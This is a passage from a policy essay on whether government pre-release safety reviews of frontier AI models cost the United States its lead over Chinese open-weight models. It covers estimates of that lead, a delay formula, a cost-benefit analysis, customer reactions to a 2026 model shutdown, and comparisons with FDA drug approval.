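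Institutes that use the same methods could also pool their results. If a model takes over a test network in six of ten attempts, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. If a second institute gets the same result, pooling gives twelve successes in twenty attempts and narrows the interval to about 36 to 81 per cent. The estimate is still rough, but the two governments have shared the cost of the attempts.

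Secrecy limits how widely governments can share test results. Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. They could share a model's success rate on a cyber range, for example, and withhold a working jailbreak. Under the American order, even the success rate is classified. The NSA might pass it to an allied intelligence agency, but a European regulator could hardly rely on it in a public decision.

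Separate reviews have drawbacks too. If five governments each took 30 days in turn, the last would finish after 150 days. By then, at the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, newer models might handle cyber tasks twice as long as models could when the reviews began. Simultaneous reviews would avoid the added delay but leave sensitive material in five places. The Congressional Research Service already warns that collecting model details in US federal systems could attract attackers.

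Governments can share a test more easily than they can agree on what to do about its results. Two governments may agree that a model can attack poorly defended networks and still disagree about its release, because one has secured its hospitals' computers and the other has not. They may also have different legal powers. Mutual recognition therefore makes most sense for test results, with each government deciding on access to the model in its own country.

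Britain wants to agree common principles during its G20 presidency in 2027, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk. The EU and all the governments in the table belong to the G20. The Prime Minister's Office says UK AISI will publish details of new standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. The institute's advice to the prime minister explains the hurry. The institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

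Others have competing plans. According to CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led standards forum, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supports an American standards body, and Japan leads a G7 safety project. Agreement on test methods looks achievable, since several institutes already share software and staff expertise. A common rule for how to respond to dangerous results looks much further off while the US administration rejects mandatory approval and China requires it for a different purpose.

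## Does review cost a country its lead?

The main political argument against review is that a country which examines its own models falls behind countries that don't. Trump gave this reason for not signing the first draft order in May 2026, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported. The argument has four premises:

1. Review makes developers release their models later.
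2. Later releases narrow the country's lead over its rivals.
3. The lead is so short that the lost days matter.
4. A country that loses the lead becomes less secure or less prosperous.

David Sacks made this argument to Trump in private. Analysts at RANE, a risk-advisory company, made it publicly after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, writing that such restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists a similar risk, that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. A prospectus covers nearly everything that could go wrong, so this is not a forecast. But Anthropic has also asked Congress for mandatory tests, so it evidently thinks the risk is worth taking.

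Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute objects more to licensing AI models than to examining them. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he argued that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone understood its benefits, and that CAISI's voluntary tests were enough. When Trump signed the order with a 30-day limit, Londoño told O'Brien it was "a step in the right direction".

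### Complaints that are not about delay

Critics often combine the argument about China with other complaints, which need different remedies.

Government review can create uncertainty for investors. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that official policy and statements in early June seemed to allow Anthropic to release Fable 5 without explicit permission, but the company's disputes with the administration made that risky. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the shutdown cut the chance of Anthropic's planned share sale taking place before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. It attributed the drop to disclosure rather than lost demand, because Anthropic would have to explain to regulators and investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. A review with published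 rules and a fixed end date would reduce this uncertainty, so the complaint applies mainly to the improvised controls of June.

Leaks of trade secrets directly threaten the lead, because a rival that stole a model's weights would catch up with that model at once. If the lead is 93 days and handing the model to officials adds a 1 per cent chance of such a theft, the expected loss is just under one day, which matters less than a few weeks of delay. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has published a real estimate. The risk of theft also calls for a different remedy than delay does, such as testing the model on the developer's own machines.

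A review also costs small developers proportionally more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It could easily survive a month's wait that might ruin a start-up. For now, few start-ups build models good enough to need a review. This burden would affect the country's lead only if a small firm would otherwise have made the next big advance.

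Political favouritism is the most serious of these complaints. Londoño told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion over which models qualify could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's own warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. The courts have given this fear some support. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. In September, however, a divided appeal panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would do much more to prevent favouritism than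 a shorter review, which would not help.

### How long the American lead is

Estimates of the lead usually compare American closed models with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

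That figure grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The company had already offered the model as a service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after the American model. A customer who didn't need the weights could therefore get the Chinese equivalent within two months.

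The size of the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Willison quotes. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By these figures, the overall lead is short but was not shrinking steadily. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought in July that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks, but by Raschka's method that model was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

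The lead in hacking is longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have narrowed this gap much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

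American review cannot be the main reason that the lead is short, because open models were already catching up within a few months when American developers could launch whenever they liked. SemiAnalysis found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, before the US government had held back any model. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

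These estimates may also understate the lead, because they count from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If officials hold an American model back for 30 days, the measured lead shrinks by 30 days even if the developer's engineers use the model throughout. The estimates therefore measure competition for customers better than military or scientific competition.

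### How many days a review adds

A review delays a launch only to the extent that it takes longer than the work the developer would have done anyway. If both start on the same day, then

added delay = max(0, review time − testing time the developer needed anyway).

The "max" means that the added delay cannot be negative, since a review that finishes early does not bring the launch forward.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after first using it internally. If a developer needs that long for its own tests and preparations, a 30-day review that starts at the same time adds no delay, and a 90-day review adds 48 days. A developer with a minor update might need only 14 days, in which case a 30-day review adds 16. If a developer submits a model only after finishing its tests, the whole review counts as delay.

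The table compares the added delay with Raschka's 93 days and with 198 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range of six to seven months.

| Case | Testing the developer still needed | Added delay | Share of the 93-day general lead | Share of the 198-day cyber lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day review | 42 days | 48 days | 52% | 24% |
| 90-day review | None | 90 days | 97% | 45% |
| 30-day review | 42 days | None | 0% | 0% |
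| 30-day review | 14 days | 16 days | 17% | 8% |
| 30-day review | None | 30 days | 32% | 15% |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Assumed to be none | 13 days | 14% | 7% |

The objection to a 90-day review was a good one, because a developer with a finished model would have lost almost the whole general lead. Ninety days is also longer than the gaps between recent Anthropic releases. Fable 5's successor came out in September, 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. With a full 90-day review, each model could have reached the public after its successor was ready.

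The case against 30 days depends on when the developer submits the model. The officials reportedly prefer nearly finished models, which pushes the added delay towards the full 30 days. A developer could submit an early version at the start and the final version for a short check at the end, which would keep most of the accuracy of a late test with less delay. The formula would then apply only to that last check.

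It also assumes that officials are ready when the model arrives. Waiting for an available tester, or for a decision on whether the model is covered, counts as review time too. The June order sets no limit on either wait.

### Whether a late launch slows research

A developer's engineers can use a model to write code and run experiments before its public launch, while officials test a copy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors in November it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If models speed up research this much, access inside the company matters far more to the next model than the public launch date, and a review that leaves internal use alone would do little damage to a country's technical lead.

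Review delays accumulate only if they hold up work on later models. If reviews add 30 days to every launch but research continues meanwhile, the first reviewed model and the tenth both come out 30 days late, because each review overlaps with work on later models. The 93-day lead falls to 63 days and stays there. But if the developer can't start the next model until it has launched the last one, the second model is 60 days late, the third is 90, and the lead disappears with the fourth, which is 120 days late.

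Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes two ways in which research depends on launches. Closed developers may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which open developers have trouble collecting, and revenue brings in the investment that pays for the next model. For a rich company, the revenue effect of a few weeks' delay is small. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so losing all its revenue for 13 days would have cost about $2.4 billion, less than 2 per cent of its available funds. A delayed model puts only a small part of revenue at risk, because customers keep paying for the older ones.

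Feedback is harder to replace. Twenty companies in a preview can find many faults, but they use a model in unusual ways less often than millions of users do. But a delay also leaves chips available for research that would otherwise serve the new model to customers. Those chips are valuable. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under expensive short-term contracts. It is therefore unclear whether a delay of a few weeks slows research on balance.

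Restricting staff access to models would affect a country's lead much more. The June export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, and the August framework could be read as limiting access for developers' staff during the review. A government that wanted to protect its country's lead would avoid both restrictions.

Delaying an American launch may also slow rivals. Chinese developers can learn from American models by distillation, which Trump administration officials describe as theft, but they can't do so on any scale when only the developer and a few partners can use the model. If half of a rival's progress came from access to new American models, a 30-day delay would slow the rival by 15 days, so the lead would shrink by only 15 days. The real share is unknown and may be much smaller, but those most concerned about distillation should expect each day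 of delay to shorten the country's lead by less than a day.

### What the lead is for

A country can want a lead for its prosperity or for its security. The launch date matters directly for trade, because a company sells more abroad if customers can buy its best model before a rival has an equivalent. Security depends on who can use the model. During a review the government's own experts have it, and they may learn about flaws in American networks before any foreign government can find them with a comparable model.

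A delay gives defenders more time to repair their systems if it postpones only the public launch, and less if it postpones only trusted partners' access. In a hypothetical case, trusted partners get an American model on 1 March, the public gets it on 1 May, and an equally capable Chinese model becomes available for download on 1 October. The partners have two months to repair their systems before criminals can use the American model, and seven months before anybody can download the Chinese one. If officials take 30 days before the partners get access and leave the public launch date unchanged, those periods shrink to about one month and six months. If officials instead add 30 days before the public launch, the first period grows to about three months and the second stays at seven.

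Executive Order 14409 places the government's 30-day review before partner access, which delays defenders' access unless the developer submits the model early. The limit on GPT-5.6 came when some partners already had the model. It did more commercial harm to OpenAI, but it was probably better for the defenders who had access.

Withholding a model can help only while the American lead lasts, because American review does not bind Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Another source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which don't matter to China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the lenient treatment of open models could even help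 Chinese open-source companies.

Downloadable models are already dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October 2026 that they had used one, GLM-5.3, to attack Firefox, a web browser whose developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Holding back an American model of the same ability would not have stopped anyone from doing this.

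That is a good argument against a long review, but a weak one if the review is short. If an equivalent model appears after six or seven months, a hospital is still better off for having used that time to repair its systems. Measures other than pre-release review can also address the lack of control over Chinese developers. Axios reports that officials have considered restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States and making companies that host them liable for security breaches.

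Chinese developers bear some safety burdens too. They have to register public services in China, though they can launch abroad while they wait. Moonshot also gave up some of its model's hacking ability, though no American official could require it to.

### When a review is worth the delay

A review pays for itself when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the days it adds. In symbols, it pays when

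p × q × H > c × D.

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, q is the chance that the review finds the flaw and leads to a repair that would not otherwise have happened, H is the harm avoided, c is the loss from one day's delay, and D is the number of days added. If D is zero, as it is for a 30-day review of a developer that needs 42 days anyway, almost any useful finding justifies the review. The review still has smaller drawbacks, such as the testers' time and the risk of a leak.

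Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth. Each day of delay would then cost the company about $18.4 million, and 30 days would cost about $553 million. If one model in twenty has a serious flaw and the review has a 40 per cent chance of getting it repaired, the chance that the review leads to a repair (p × q) is 2 per cent. Because that chance is small, the review is worth its cost only if the flaw would have caused more than about $28 billion in harm. For a delay of 13 days, the threshold is $12 billion.

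A more pessimistic assumption is that one model in five has a serious flaw and the review repairs half of these flaws. The 30-day review is then worth its cost if the harm from a flaw exceeds about $5.5 billion. If only one model in a hundred has such a flaw and the review repairs one flaw in ten, the harm has to exceed $553 billion. These probabilities are all invented, and nobody has the data to rule any of them out.

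Only D is known even roughly, and only for GPT-5.6. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before launch, so flaws are common, but nobody knows how many would have led to serious harm. Altman's remark about the changes to GPT-5.6 suggests that q is above zero, but not by how much. Estimates of H range from a few minor thefts to a disaster that no company could pay for. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

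The cost of each day of delay is also uncertain. Lost revenue overstates the country's loss in one way, because some of the money goes to another American company, but understates it in another, because customers usually value a product at more than its price. Neither lost revenue nor these adjustments include the value of a day of national lead, which is the main point of the objection. Opponents of review have not estimated that value, and doing so would be hard.

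The formula also treats delay as purely harmful. When partners already have the model, extra days give them time to make repairs, which reduces c. Commey calculated that the size of this benefit depends mostly on how quickly they make those repairs. If the model is unusually good at hacking and defenders work quickly, the net loss from a day of delay could even be negative. Defenders have nothing to prepare for a model that is merely better at writing emails, so c is just the lost business.

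This is a reason to review few models and review them thoroughly. Both p and H are higher for a model that can take over networks than for a routine update, while the loss from a day's delay may be about the same. A rule that sends every new version through the same 30-day review would repeat that loss many times for little benefit.

### What customers did in June and July 2026

The Fable 5 shutdown is the best available test of whether holding back a model drives customers away, because Anthropic has since published its accounts. The accounts do not show a measurable loss from the shutdown. Revenue grew by about 144 per cent to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, although the model was offline for the last 18 days of June. Growth slowed to about 47 per cent in the third quarter, which began on 1 July, the day the model came back, and revenue reached $17.0 billion.

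Part of the slowdown could come from customers who lost confidence in June and later signed with another company, but there are other explanations. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that users disliked some of the company's other models, that Fable had problems with data retention, that OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive, and that some people blame a seasonal dip. Quarterly totals don't separate these causes from the shutdown, or measure how much faster Anthropic might have grown in June with its best model on sale.

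Anthropic did not estimate the financial cost of the episode in the passages that Reuters reported. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes the June controls as one of several government actions that the company listed as risks. Anthropic warned that officials could do the same again and that such measures could damage its reputation. Its sentence about possible "material revenue losses" concerned the Pentagon dispute and Trump's February instruction that federal agencies stop using its models.

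Customers who did leave had other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June because of the earlier dispute. Most large customers appear to have stayed. At the end of September, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the past year, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. However, that last figure covers twelve months of extremely fast growth, so it would not reveal a two-week drop in spending.

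Demand for a Chinese model surged that summer, but too late for the shutdown to be an obvious cause. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. By then Fable 5 had been back for about two weeks and anyone could use GPT-5.6. Some foreign companies may have wanted a model that Washington could not switch off, and the June order gave them good reason to, but price is a simpler explanation for much of the demand. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found Chinese open models far cheaper to use than American ones, and Moonshot later priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the rate of Claude Opus 5.5.

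The lack of a visible loss is only moderately reassuring, because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, older Claude models stayed on sale, and no Chinese model was clearly better. A 90-day review that let a rival overtake an American developer could have a much larger effect. A better study would compare foreign customers' spending before and after 12 June with spending on a model that stayed available, such as GPT-5.5. The companies have the data for this but have not published it.

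### Lessons from drug approval

Drug regulation provides decades of evidence on the effects of making producers wait. Economists have long accused the FDA of causing unnecessary deaths by keeping good drugs from patients. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law, which made companies prove that their drugs worked, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the law could not explain the whole decline.

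A change in 1992 allows a cleaner test of delay. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, in return for committing to review deadlines. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the quicker access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the agency later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit was therefore about two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm.

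Review times can affect where a company launches first, as opponents of AI review fear. Mary Olson found in 2009 that drugs became more likely to reach the United States before other markets once its reviews got faster. But Congress shortened those reviews by using the fees to pay for more reviewers, and it still required approval. An American AI institute with more testers could likewise finish sooner without testing less.

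Deadlines may make review less careful. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the effect is real, reviewers under time pressure approve some drugs that they would otherwise have examined longer. AI testers with a fixed 30-day limit could face similar pressure, though they do not approve models under the current order.

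Reviewing AI models differs from reviewing medicines in several ways. Foreign drug makers also need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, so its delays don't give them an advantage there, whereas the American AI framework doesn't apply to Chinese developers. A patient who can't get a new drug may die, while a company that can't get a new model can usually keep using the old one. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital harms people who never used it and had no say in its release, which is a stronger reason for the government to be involved.

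An AI review has to be many times faster than a drug review to be equally tolerable for the company. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. That is about a twelfth of ten years, and drugs commonly take at least that long to develop. A patent then protects them from copies for years. A thirty-day AI review would take up well over a third of the time between Anthropic's recent releases, and a rival is free to launch an equivalent model in the meantime.

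AI testers also have less evidence than drug regulators. A drug company submits results from patient trials, and the drug it sells is the one it tested. An AI model can become more capable after its review, which makes a long review before release less valuable and continued testing afterwards more useful.
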